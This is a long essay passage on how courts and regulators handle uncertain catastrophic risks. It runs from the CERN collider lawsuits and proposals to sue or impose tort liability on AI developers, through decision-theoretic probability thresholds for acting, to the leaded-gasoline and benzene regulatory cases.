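A New York court took a more cautious approach in *Brennan v. Gellick* (1892). It refused to stop bedrock blasting that had already damaged a neighbor's property, but invited the neighbor to apply again if enough evidence accumulated. This approach makes sense for harms that build up gradually or happen repeatedly, but a harm that could happen only once and destroy everything might leave no chance to apply again.

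### The collider suits

The European Organization for Nuclear Research (CERN) built the Large Hadron Collider, a ring seventeen miles around under the French-Swiss border, where physicists smash particles together at very high energies. Before it started up, a few critics feared that the collisions would create microscopic black holes that would not evaporate but grow until they swallowed the Earth, and several of these critics went to court.

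Lawsuits to stop CERN's collider failed in Switzerland because treaties protect CERN from being sued there. The European Court of Human Rights refused a request to halt the collider, sending a short e-mail that gave no reasons. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint in 2010. It held that the complainant had to show at least a conceivable link between the experiments and the end of the world, however great the damage she feared.

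Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii without a lawyer. They wanted to stop several federal agencies and CERN from operating the collider, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008). The US government had helped pay for the collider, so they relied on a statute that requires the government to study the environmental effects of its major actions. In *But the World Might Explode*, the Atlantic Legal Foundation, which filed a brief against them, called the suit an attempt at a "judicial veto of valuable research".

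Judge Helen Gillmor was more polite, writing that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", according to Johnson. But she dismissed the suit because the American share in the project was too small for the statute to apply. She thought the dispute belonged in the political process.

Wagner appealed and lost for a different reason. The Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) held that he lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. A plaintiff must show that he has suffered or faces a real injury, that the defendant's conduct caused it, and that the court could remedy it. For a future injury, Wagner needed to show a "credible threat of harm". The judges said that he had alleged "potential adverse consequences" at most and that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. They added, in the ruling reprinted in Symmetry's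 *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), that the US government did not control the collider, so its failure to write an environmental report would not cause the Earth's destruction.

So no physicist on either side faced cross-examination. Yet the Ninth Circuit was judging the danger when it called Wagner's fear speculative. The judges were very probably right, but they decided this in a few sentences without hearing any expert. A plaintiff may therefore fail the standing test because judges find the science weak, before they have applied any test of scientific evidence to it.

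### Judging experts whom no judge can check

Johnson, a law professor, asked what a court should have done if it had considered the physics. He thought *Daubert* would not help. The direct way to test whether the collider would destroy the Earth was to switch it on. Peer review favored CERN, whose main safety paper had appeared in a leading journal, but physicists had also examined the papers that critics put online. CERN's physicists also had general acceptance, but the relevant field was the one that wanted to run the experiment.

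Johnson overstated the problem of testing. CERN's 2008 safety argument relied partly on observations of white dwarf stars. Cosmic rays strike these stars at very high energies, and if such collisions produced dangerous black holes, the old white dwarfs that astronomers observe should no longer exist. A judge could have asked experts about that reasoning without anyone switching on the collider. But Johnson was right that no judge could have checked the mathematics, least of all in the days or weeks before an early hearing.

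He proposed that judges should instead estimate the chance that the experts were mistaken, by examining the kinds of thing that courts understand:

1. **The theory.** A judge should trust a safety claim less if it relies on new or fast-changing theory. In 1999 physicists said that no foreseeable accelerator could make black holes, and two years later others showed that the collider might. Physicists then said that the black holes would evaporate, until a pioneer of that theory questioned it in 2004. CERN moved to a different argument.
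2. **The work itself.** Long and complicated chains of argument leave more room for miscalculations, poor data and bad assumptions.
3. **Groupthink and neglect.** Capable people can talk themselves out of seeing a danger. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* blamed NASA's culture as much as the piece of foam that struck the shuttle.
4. **Self-interest.** Experts may shade their conclusions to protect money or careers, as the tobacco industry's scientists did.

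A judge could issue an injunction based on one or more of these. Johnson's preliminary assessment was "unpromising for CERN", although he thought a disaster unlikely and took no position on whether a court should stop the machine.

The proposal makes good use of judges' experience in deciding whom to believe and their power to order an organization to hand over its internal documents. But a judge with a long list of reasons to distrust the experts still doesn't know how likely the disaster is. Almost any new field would do badly on the first two questions. The changing safety arguments are ambiguous as well, since physicists should drop an argument when a critic finds a flaw in it. Johnson himself warned that courts could become "marionettes" for anyone who wanted to stop research too complicated for laymen to follow. The collider has now run for years without causing a disaster, which fits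 the physicists' predictions, although Johnson had pointed out in advance that a safe record would not strictly prove the next year safe.

His questions would give a more mixed result for AI. The theory is new and changes quickly, which should reduce a judge's confidence in anyone who claims to know whether advanced AI is safe. The question about self-interest has a different answer than it did for CERN, because the physicists who wanted to run the collider said it was harmless, while several people who run AI companies say their own products could be disastrous. A warning is more credible when it could hurt the speaker's business, but these executives may also gain from it, because investors could take a claim that AI is dangerous as a claim that it is powerful.

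### Suing to prevent an AI disaster

Such warnings have led people to ask whether anyone could sue the companies before a disaster happens. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon*, published in September 2026, summed up lawyers' view as "Not So Fast" in the rest of its headline. The recent cases on standing, imminence and proof show why lawyers are cautious.

Courts don't agree on how close a future harm must be before someone can sue over it. In a dispute reported by FindLaw, the defendants argued that the injury must be "certainly impending", a phrase from the Supreme Court surveillance case *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). The plaintiffs argued that a credible threat is enough, which is a more lenient test. Nobody could show that an AI catastrophe is certain, so a suit over that risk would fail the first test at the outset.

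A suit might survive under the second. When restaurant owners challenged Berkeley's restrictions on natural gas, the Ninth Circuit accepted a "credible threat" of "probabilistic harm", and the owners did not have to say how soon it would come, according to a summary from Lewis & Clark Law School. But a restriction on gas would obviously hurt people who cook with it. A closer comparison to AI risk is a suit by environmental groups over oil refineries' use of hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic chemical. In *Clean Air Council, et al. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, et al* (2026), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the complaint in June because the groups had not alleged a credible threat that the harm would materialize. He allowed them to amend it. If plaintiffs can fail at this stage over a known poison at existing refineries, people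 who fear a future AI system will find it even harder to succeed.

Better scientific evidence would not remove every obstacle in court. ELR's *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026) reports another Ninth Circuit decision from June, in a case where 22 young people challenged three presidential orders intended to increase the use of fossil fuels. They lost, even though the evidence for climate change is far more complete than the evidence for an AI catastrophe. Law360's *9th Circuit Affirms Lack Of Standing In Youths’ Climate Change Suit* (2026) reports that the judges found their injuries too speculative to trace to those particular orders, and found that the remedy they wanted was beyond a court's constitutional powers. Someone suing one AI developer would run into both problems, because the catastrophe might come from a competitor's system and an order that stopped one company could leave the others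 free to continue.

State courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing, so a plaintiff might get further there, but she would still have to prove her claim. She would have one advantage over Musk, who relied on Russell's borrowed probabilities. Under the federal rules of evidence, and similar rules in many states, a company's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent uses them against it. A plaintiff suing an AI company could therefore quote its chief executive's estimate of the risk of extinction. The quote would embarrass the company and might persuade a judge to take the danger seriously, even if the executive had no method for arriving at his estimate.

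### Putting a price on a near miss

Another possibility is to wait until an AI system causes a smaller accident and then make the developer pay for the larger one it risked. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful, but Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so large that no one could pay for them, or no one would be alive to collect. He would use punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, to impose some of that liability earlier, in cases where the victims can still sue.

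As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company releases a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected cost is $1 billion, which the company will never pay. Suppose the same weakness also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident with $100 million in damage. Because the smaller accident would happen only once in a hundred such releases, a court would have to add $100 billion in punitive damages each time to make the company bear the full expected cost of the catastrophe.

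Weil explained in reply to a reader that the developer would owe these damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the smaller accident would also have reduced the risk of the catastrophe. A crash caused by an AI system's poor computer vision, for example, might reveal little about whether the system could escape human control. He also conceded that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely.

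Existing law would not allow most of this. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal, Weil writes that victims must now prove negligence and that courts can award punitive damages only within narrow limits. He would make developers liable even when they had taken reasonable care. By February 2026 he had added a requirement to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous systems, according to an announcement by Harvard College (2026). In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability should be the main instrument, in reply to scholars who had argued that it should fill gaps until regulators take over.

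A legislature could change some of these rules, but the Constitution would still limit punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is a thousand times the compensation. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit, who would include nearly everyone at risk in Weil's cases.

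His proposal would also make the probability of catastrophe a central issue at trial. An expert's estimate would fit the case because the size of the award would depend on it, but the estimate would also have to be reliable. If the plaintiff's expert put the risk in the example at 1 in 10,000 and the company's expert put it at 1 in 100,000, the resulting awards would differ by $90 billion. If the judge excluded both estimates as unreliable, the company would pay nothing for the risk of catastrophe, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof and would have failed to prove any such risk.

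### How much of the contrast survives?

The lawsuits Weil proposes would begin with a past accident, but their outcome would depend on how the court assessed a disaster that had not happened, so the distinction between past and future explains little by itself. Judges forecast when a statute requires it and when they can issue an order against an identifiable defendant. They are more comfortable forecasting familiar kinds of events, such as price rises after mergers or landslides above mines. An AI catastrophe would be the first of its kind, would threaten everyone, and could come from any of several companies. Those features would trouble a court more than the fact that the catastrophe was still in the future.

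Part of Blackmun's contrast still holds, however. A judge who wrongly excludes an expert after an injury may deprive the victim of compensation. In a case meant to prevent an injury, the same mistake can allow it to happen. Wrongly issuing an injunction can also hurt people, if it stops useful work to prevent a harm that would never have occurred. The rules for admitting experts do not specify which of these mistakes a judge should risk.

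## How probable must a danger be before action is justified?

A judge or an official who must risk one of two errors can compare how much harm each would do. Acting against a danger that is not real is a false positive, and failing to act against a real one is a false negative. In *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968), the law professor John Kaplan used the harm from these errors to work out how sure a court should be before it convicts a defendant or finds for a plaintiff. The same reasoning gives a probability threshold for acting against a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

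### The costs of two mistakes

Suppose that a danger is real with probability p, that a false positive costs F and that a false negative costs M. Someone who acts is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p)F. Someone who does nothing is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost of doing nothing is pM. Acting is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

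p > F / (F + M)

Kaplan wrote this in terms of convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* sets out his version, which is algebraically the same.

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, the "more likely than not" standard of most civil suits. Justice John Marshall Harlan defended that standard in 1970 by arguing that, in a private suit over money, a wrong verdict for one side is generally no worse than a wrong verdict for the other. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer. He was comparing numbers of people, not how bad each error is, but people often read the ten-to-one ratio of harms into his saying.

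Suppose that missing a catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as regulating needlessly. The threshold then falls to 1/1,001, or about 0.001. A government that accepts this ratio should act on any danger whose probability is above that threshold, even if the danger is almost certainly not real.

The threshold depends on the ratio of the harm from needless regulation to the harm from the catastrophe, not on the size of either. Courts often justify the strict standard in criminal cases by how much the defendant stands to lose. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, replies that high stakes also make false acquittals worse, and that increasing both harms by the same factor leaves the threshold unchanged. This matters for AI because needless regulation could also do great harm. If it did a tenth as much harm as the catastrophe, for example by delaying important medicines, the threshold would be 1/11,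 or about 9 percent. So anyone who proposes a threshold of 0.001 is making a claim about the harm from regulation as well as the size of the disaster.

Kaplan wanted some facts that could affect this calculation kept from jurors. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, he approved of withholding a defendant's criminal record because jurors who were afraid to release a man might convict him even if they thought he was innocent of the crime. Rule 403 guards against a similar problem. A juror in Musk's case who was frightened by an extinction estimate might have demanded less proof that OpenAI had broken its promises, even though the verdict would not have made extinction less likely.

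### A formula for injunctions

Judges compare the costs of errors openly when they decide on preliminary injunctions, which are orders that last until a trial. Richard Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, a decision of the federal appeals court in Chicago, put the comparison into algebra. A maker of surgical staplers had dropped its distributor, which wanted to keep the contract alive until the trial. Posner wrote that a judge should grant such an order only if:

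P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. Harm to other people is added to Hp if refusing the order would cause it, and to Hd if granting the order would. Solving for P gives Hd/(Hd + Hp), which is Kaplan's threshold written with different symbols. Posner upheld the order. The manufacturer was insolvent and might never pay damages, while the distributor had posted a $5 million bond to compensate the manufacturer if the order turned out to be wrong.

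Posner said the formula was "not offered as a new legal standard" and only summarized the test courts already used. Judge Luther Swygert objected in dissent that the majority never assigned a number to any of its variables, and he doubted anyone could. In the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, Judge Hubert Will called the formula "intellectually diverting" and treated it as dictum, a remark that does not bind later courts. In *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* (1987), the law professor Linda Mullenix called Posner's attempts to quantify procedure "an abomination in theory and practice".

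Posner's formula is not well suited to future dangers, because P is the chance that the law is on the plaintiff's side, not the chance of a disaster. The chance of a disaster has to enter through Hp, as an expected harm. The formula sets no minimum for that chance, so a plaintiff with a strong legal claim could stop an activity that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an enormous loss. Federal courts do require a minimum. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute over naval sonar and whales, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible.

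### Measures that only partly work

Kaplan's threshold is easiest to apply when acting removes the danger completely, but regulation rarely does. Suppose that a measure costs C whether or not the danger is real, and that it averts a share e of the loss L, either by making the disaster less likely or by making it smaller. The expected benefit is p × e × L, so the measure is worth its cost when:

p > C / (eL)

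This is the earlier threshold with F = C and M = eL − C, where M is the net benefit a government gives up by not acting against a real danger.

Take a measure that costs $10 billion and averts 10 percent of a $10 trillion catastrophe. If the danger is real, the measure saves $1 trillion on average, so it pays when the probability of catastrophe is above 1 percent. The threshold is much higher if the measure works less well or has hidden costs:

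| Share of the loss averted | Threshold if the measure costs $10 billion | Threshold if hidden costs bring it to $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| 1 percent | 10 percent | 50 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 100 percent | Never worth it |

The measure's effectiveness depends partly on whether people obey it. Kaplow assumes perfect enforcement in his main analysis of rules for future conduct, but he concedes that this is often unrealistic. A utility can hardly run an unlicensed nuclear power plant in secret, whereas prohibited drugs are widely sold. A rule for AI developers in one country might be easy to enforce there but still avert only a small share of the loss, if a developer abroad could just as well cause the catastrophe.

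Hidden costs include useful products that no one builds and competitors that never enter the market. A measure could also increase the danger, for instance by moving work from careful developers to careless ones. In that case e is negative, and no probability of catastrophe would justify the measure.

The cost and the probability also have to apply to the same period. If the $10 billion is a yearly cost and the measure has to run for ten years, the total is $100 billion, and the threshold becomes a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over the decade. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about a proposed law because they estimate its cost or effectiveness differently.

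### Can scientists leave the costs to someone else?

These formulas suggest a division of labor in which scientists estimate p and officials judge the costs. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists have to judge costs too. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and "how sure we need to be" depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had framed the question that way.

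Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, a term that Henschen's *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk* traces to Carl Hempel. The obvious answer to Rudner is that scientists should report probabilities without accepting or rejecting hypotheses. Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) defends this answer with the example of polio vaccine. The probability that a batch is free of live virus may be high enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but too low for vaccinating children. A scientist who accepts that the batch is safe, instead of reporting the probability, has to guess what people will use it for.

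Jeffrey's advice is good for experts who advise governments, since an official can combine a probability with her own view of the consequences. But it does not remove every value judgment from the science. Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability is accepting the hypothesis that this probability is correct. The philosopher of science Heather Douglas gave a concrete example in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Pathologists examined slides of rat livers from studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and disagreed about which rats had tumors. Counting doubtful cases as tumors produces more false positives, and not counting them produces more false negatives. Either choice affects any probability that someone later calculates from the slides.

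Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes an older position that values may influence what scientists investigate but not how they justify their conclusions. The liver slides are a problem for that position because classifying them is part of the justification. AI researchers face a similar choice when they decide whether a model's ambiguous answer counts as deception. They can't avoid the choice, but they can report how they classified the ambiguous answers and how a different classification would change the result.

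### Talbot Page and weak tests

The economist Talbot Page examined the harm done by these errors in *A Generic View of Toxic Chemicals and Similar Risks* (1978). He focused on risks where the chance of disaster is small, the loss would be enormous and the benefit of going ahead is modest. Institutions that mainly try to avoid false positives, as criminal courts do, will handle such risks badly, because the false negatives do far more harm. Page wanted governments to weigh each error by its probability and the harm it would cause, not to ban everything that might be dangerous.

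Page used the term "zero-infinity" dilemmas for problems in which the probability of harm seems close to zero and the loss close to infinite. His later paper, *A Framework for Unreasonable Risk in the Toxic Substances Control Act*, combined these dilemmas with another common feature of toxic chemicals, which is that tests often have little statistical power and so are likely to miss a real danger.

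A test that finds no harm may be only weak evidence of safety. Suppose a chemical gives cancer to 1 in every 100 animals exposed to it, and no animal would get this cancer otherwise. If a laboratory exposes 50 animals, the chance that none gets cancer is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 60 percent, so the test will probably miss the danger. If an official had thought there was a 10 percent chance that the chemical was this dangerous, a clean result should lower her estimate only to about 6 percent. If people are as sensitive as the animals, a chemical this dangerous would cause 10,000 cancers among a million people exposed to it.

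Page added that a complete definition of unreasonable risk would consider equity as well as expected cost. The owners of a chemical plant may get most of the benefit while its neighbors bear most of the risk. The formulas above add everyone's gains and losses together, so a risk can count as reasonable under them even if the neighbors never agreed to bear it.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

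If a large enough loss can justify acting on a small probability, a larger one can justify acting on almost any probability. Jeffrey noticed this pattern in Socrates' argument that knowledge is valuable enough to seek even if we will probably not find it. If success is worth 1,000 times the wasted effort, it is rational to try when the chance of success is about 0.001. Jeffrey compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of infinite reward makes it rational to bet on God's existence.

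The same pattern can produce absurd policies. Suppose someone counts all the future generations who would never live and values human extinction at $10 quintillion. The $10 billion measure that averts 10 percent of the loss would then be justified at a probability of 1 in 100 million, down from 1 percent. Anyone with an outlandish story about the end of the world could claim odds like that, and a government that acted on a hundred such stories would spend $1 trillion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made fun of this reasoning in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which an unarmed mugger talks Pascal out of his wallet by promising a fantastically large reward.

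One solution is to ignore any probability below some cutoff. But a cutoff is arbitrary, and people can evade it by dividing up a risk. If each of 1,000 projects has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a regulator who examines them one at a time and ignores anything below 1 in 100,000 will approve them all and accept a total risk of about 1 in 1,000. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) that no rule is fully satisfactory, because any theory must sacrifice a sure good for a tiny chance of something vastly better, refuse enormous potential gains to avoid tiny increases in risk, or give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

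A better reply for practical purposes concerns e. If the only evidence for a danger is that nobody can rule it out, nobody can say whether a given measure would reduce the danger or increase it. The money would also do more good against a more likely threat. This reply has less force when people understand the danger and know what would help. An asteroid is extremely unlikely to destroy civilization in the next century, but astronomers can calculate orbits, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. Paying for asteroid defense is therefore quite different from paying Pascal's mugger.

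The Pascal's wager problem is also easy to exaggerate, because it concerns probabilities like 1 in 100 million, while the threshold in the main example was 1 percent. Homeowners buy insurance against fires that have less than a 1 percent chance of happening in a given year, and this is generally considered sensible.

### When nobody knows the probability

Swygert's complaint about Posner's variables applies with more force to a catastrophe that has never happened. Turning evidence into a probability requires knowing how common the danger is to begin with. Kaplow gives the example of a court that sees 20 people who did something harmful and 100 who did something harmless. One kind of evidence turns up in 10 percent of the harmful cases and 5 percent of the harmless ones. That makes two harmful cases and five harmless ones, so the chance that any of those seven people did harm is only 29 percent,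 even though the evidence is twice as likely when a person did harm.

"Twice as likely" is a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly evidence supports one hypothesis over another. Kaplow (2024) observes that lawyers discuss these ratios mainly for expert evidence such as DNA tests, while doctors, businesses and governments use them much more widely. A doctor can combine the ratio for a test with records of how many patients have the disease. No such records exist for AI catastrophe, and experts' published estimates differ widely.

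Jeffrey reported that an influential school of statisticians thought that in many cases no numerical probability could be justified. This does not mean the probability is zero. For such cases, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed minimax, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey called it a counsel of "extreme conservatism or pessimism", and Wald had shown that it usually amounts to assuming the least favorable probabilities. However unlikely a catastrophe was, minimax would require almost any precaution that was less bad than the catastrophe. If the precaution could also end in disaster, minimax might give no useful guidance.

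An official only needs to know whether the probability of a danger is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. If the threshold is 1 percent, people who estimate the danger at 2 percent and at 20 percent can vote for the same law. In *Circular A-4* (2003), the White House budget office recommends a similar calculation for agencies that cannot put a value on some of a rule's benefits. The agency works out how large those benefits would have to be for the rule to break even, then considers whether that is plausible.

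A probability threshold is harder to apply when the estimates fall on both sides of it. Suppose the threshold is 1 percent and an official finds 0.01 percent and 10 percent equally believable. She could take the average, about 5 percent, and act. But that average comes almost entirely from the higher figure, so a critic will ask why it deserves half the weight, and she may have no good answer. She still has to decide, and if she does nothing because the probability is unknown, the outcome will be the same as if she had judged it to be below 1 percent.

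### Is probability the right target?

Kaplow's objection is more basic, because he thinks that even courts should not aim for a probability threshold. He compares verdicts to medical treatment. A sensible doctor would consider how much an operation would help a patient who needed it and harm one who did not. She would not operate on every patient who was more than 50 percent likely to have a disease, or let ten sick patients go untreated to spare one healthy patient from surgery.

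Kaplan's formula already accounts for such costs. But a verdict also affects people who are not in court. If courts hold people liable on weaker evidence, they deter more harmful acts, but they also discourage harmless ones that could look harmful, as when doctors avoid risky patients for fear of lawsuits. Kaplow argues that the standard of proof should depend on how many acts of each kind it prevents and how much good or harm those acts would do. These factors have little to do with whether a particular defendant is probably liable. A stricter standard can even lead to more mistaken findings of liability because it deters fewer harmful acts. More harmful acts lead to more investigations, in which the authorities may blame the wrong person.

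A later part of the same article contains the best reply. When a government decides whether to license a driver, approve a drug or permit a merger, the decision itself determines what happens next. Kaplow finds that the probability of harm is then directly relevant, as are the harms and benefits of each outcome, and that the threshold would be "very low when acts posed great harm". For example, an examiner should demand more assurance from someone who wants to drive trucks full of hazardous chemicals than from an ordinary driver.

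His objection is therefore stronger against the civil standard of proof than against the use of a threshold in policy. It still has some force in policy because companies anticipate regulators' decisions. If a regulator is likely to refuse permission for a new AI system, developers may not invest in building it, whether or not it would have been dangerous. An estimate of C should include the systems that no one builds for this reason.

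### Partial measures and better information

All these thresholds treat the decision as a choice between acting and not acting, which it sometimes is. Jeffrey's example is a skater who wonders whether the ice on a lake will hold. The skater can adjust a bet on the ice to match his confidence, but he cannot arrange "to fall in only part way". Similarly, when the evidence is 30 percent convincing, a court generally cannot find the defendant 30 percent liable.

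A legislature has more options, and each has its own threshold. In the example of the $10 trillion catastrophe, if a rule requiring companies to report dangerous incidents costs $100 million and averts 1 percent of the loss, it pays for itself if the catastrophe's probability is above 0.1 percent. If a ban costs $1 trillion and averts half of the loss, it pays for itself only if the probability is above 20 percent. Someone who puts the probability at 2 percent should support the reporting rule and oppose the ban. A legislature that already has the reporting rule should judge any further measure by the additional loss it would avert.

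A wrong decision does less harm if it can be reversed. Posner noted that the manufacturer could ask the trial judge to dissolve the injunction at any time, and he expected the judge to bear in mind that the balance of harms might change if the order lasted for years. A temporary regulation has the same advantage if the legislature actually lets it expire. A decision to delay action can also be reversed, but only until the disaster happens.

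Officials can also pay for more information, and Page included testing among the options a regulator should compare. Suppose an official puts the probability of the catastrophe at 0.5 percent, below the 1 percent at which the $10 billion measure becomes worth taking. Suppose also that a study would detect a real danger half the time and raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time. If the study raised an alarm, the probability would rise to about 4.8 percent and the measure would be worth taking. Allowing for false alarms, the official should be willing to pay up to nearly $2 billion for the study. It is worth that much only if the results arrive in time and the government is prepared to spend $10 billion on an alarm that would be false about 95 percent of the time.

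## What may regulators and legislatures act on when the science is incomplete?

Officials often have to decide whether to act before any study can settle the matter. Congress sets the threshold a federal agency must meet, with statutory words such as "endanger" or "reasonably necessary", and judges decide what those words require when somebody sues. Three cases between 1976 and 1983, over leaded gasoline, benzene and nuclear waste, show how little certainty an agency needs to act and when it has too little.

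### Leaded gasoline and the word "endanger"

Refiners began adding lead to gasoline in 1923 to raise its octane rating, and by the mid-1970s about 90 percent of American motor gasoline contained it. The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 EPA ordered refiners to reduce lead over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. Lead manufacturers and refiners sued, and the case reached the full bench of the federal appeals court in Washington.

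The parties in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) agreed that lead is toxic in high concentrations, that people can absorb it from the air, and that about 90 percent of the lead in the air came from gasoline engines. They disagreed about how much of the lead in people's blood came from cars. Most people took in more lead from food, and some children in old city housing ate flakes of lead paint. The companies argued that EPA had to prove actual harm from gasoline alone, or at least show that such harm was probable.

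Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, replied that a hurricane can endanger a town even if it ends up missing it. He held that danger depends on both probability and severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can endanger the public as much as a greater risk of a lesser harm. This is the trade-off in Kaplan's formula, though Wright attached no numbers to it. He also allowed EPA to consider lead from gasoline together with lead from all other sources. He thought measuring the effect of gasoline lead alone would be like asking what harm the fifteenth sleeping pill does to someone who has swallowed fourteen.

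Wright explained why EPA could not get better proof. Lead emissions had been at their current level for 20 years at most, so nobody had yet lived a whole life with them. Everyone breathed the same air, which left no unexposed group for comparison, and deliberately giving people large doses of lead would be indecent. If EPA waited for certainty, it would have to wait until people had been harmed.

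EPA could therefore rely on trends, on theoretical projections from imperfect data, and on "suspected, but not completely substantiated, relationships between facts". It could not act on "hunches or wild guesses", and it had to explain its reasoning. Some of the inferences Wright allowed are close to those in *Joiner*, where the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of expert testimony because of the "analytical gap" between the data and the experts' conclusions.

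Even so, EPA had a good deal of evidence. Doctors had seen lead kill people, and the open question was what smaller amounts did. The agency had published three reviews of the science, held hearings in three cities and invited public comment. *Ethyl* is strong authority for extrapolating from a known harm to the effects of lower doses, but less so for acting against a harm nobody has observed.

Wright also relied on *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), in which another appeals court went further. A company was dumping mine waste containing asbestos-like fibers into Lake Superior, from which several towns drew their water. The claim that swallowing the fibers causes cancer rested on what the judges called an "acceptable but unproved medical theory". They found this enough to make the company stop, but gave it a reasonable time to do so because the risk seemed remote.

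The *Ethyl* judges upheld the rules five to four, after a smaller panel of the same court had struck them down. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) observed that their opinions covered "the entire gamut" of judicial responses to precautionary regulation. Congress evidently preferred the majority's view. In 1977 it amended several parts of the Clean Air Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public. One of those parts had required an actual "adverse effect", which Wright had read as requiring proof of harm.

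### Benzene and significant risk

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tried a more ambitious argument in 1978, when it cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene was known to cause leukemia at high doses, such as the 150 to 650 parts per million that shoemakers in one set of Turkish studies had breathed.

There was very little evidence that benzene was harmful at 10 parts per million. Dow Chemical researchers had found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would be normal, and the three men had apparently never been exposed to more than 9 parts per million. But the researchers declined to blame benzene, because all three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals. OSHA instead applied its general policy for substances that cause cancer, which was to assume that no dose was safe unless industry could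 prove otherwise and to set the lowest limit that companies could feasibly meet. It estimated that the new limit would require about $266 million in equipment and reduce the exposure of about 35,000 workers.

In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, five U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected OSHA's new limit on benzene exposure without agreeing on a single opinion. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the largest group of them. The statute defined a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe employment, and Stevens took this to mean that OSHA must first find a significant risk. The agency therefore had the burden of proving that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million "more likely than not" presented such a risk.

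This resembles the standard in a civil trial, but OSHA had to show that a significant risk probably existed, and a risk can be significant even if it will probably not injure any particular worker. Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a glass of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant. A reasonable official might well act, however, if regularly breathing gasoline vapor had a one in a thousand chance of killing a person. In the invented case of Ana Brandt, the extra risk of leukemia was slightly more than one in a thousand, so a regulator could probably limit the solvent on the same evidence with which Brandt would lose her lawsuit.

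Stevens added that the significance requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability or come close to scientific certainty, and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. But it had to address whether the risk was significant. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is about 1 death for every 2,000 workers, half the risk in Stevens's gasoline example. OSHA rejected this estimate but did not offer its own.

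In 1987 the agency set the limit at 1 part per million again, this time after estimating that a working lifetime of exposure at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers. The Supreme Court's requirement produced much better evidence, but it also left workers with the old limit for years.

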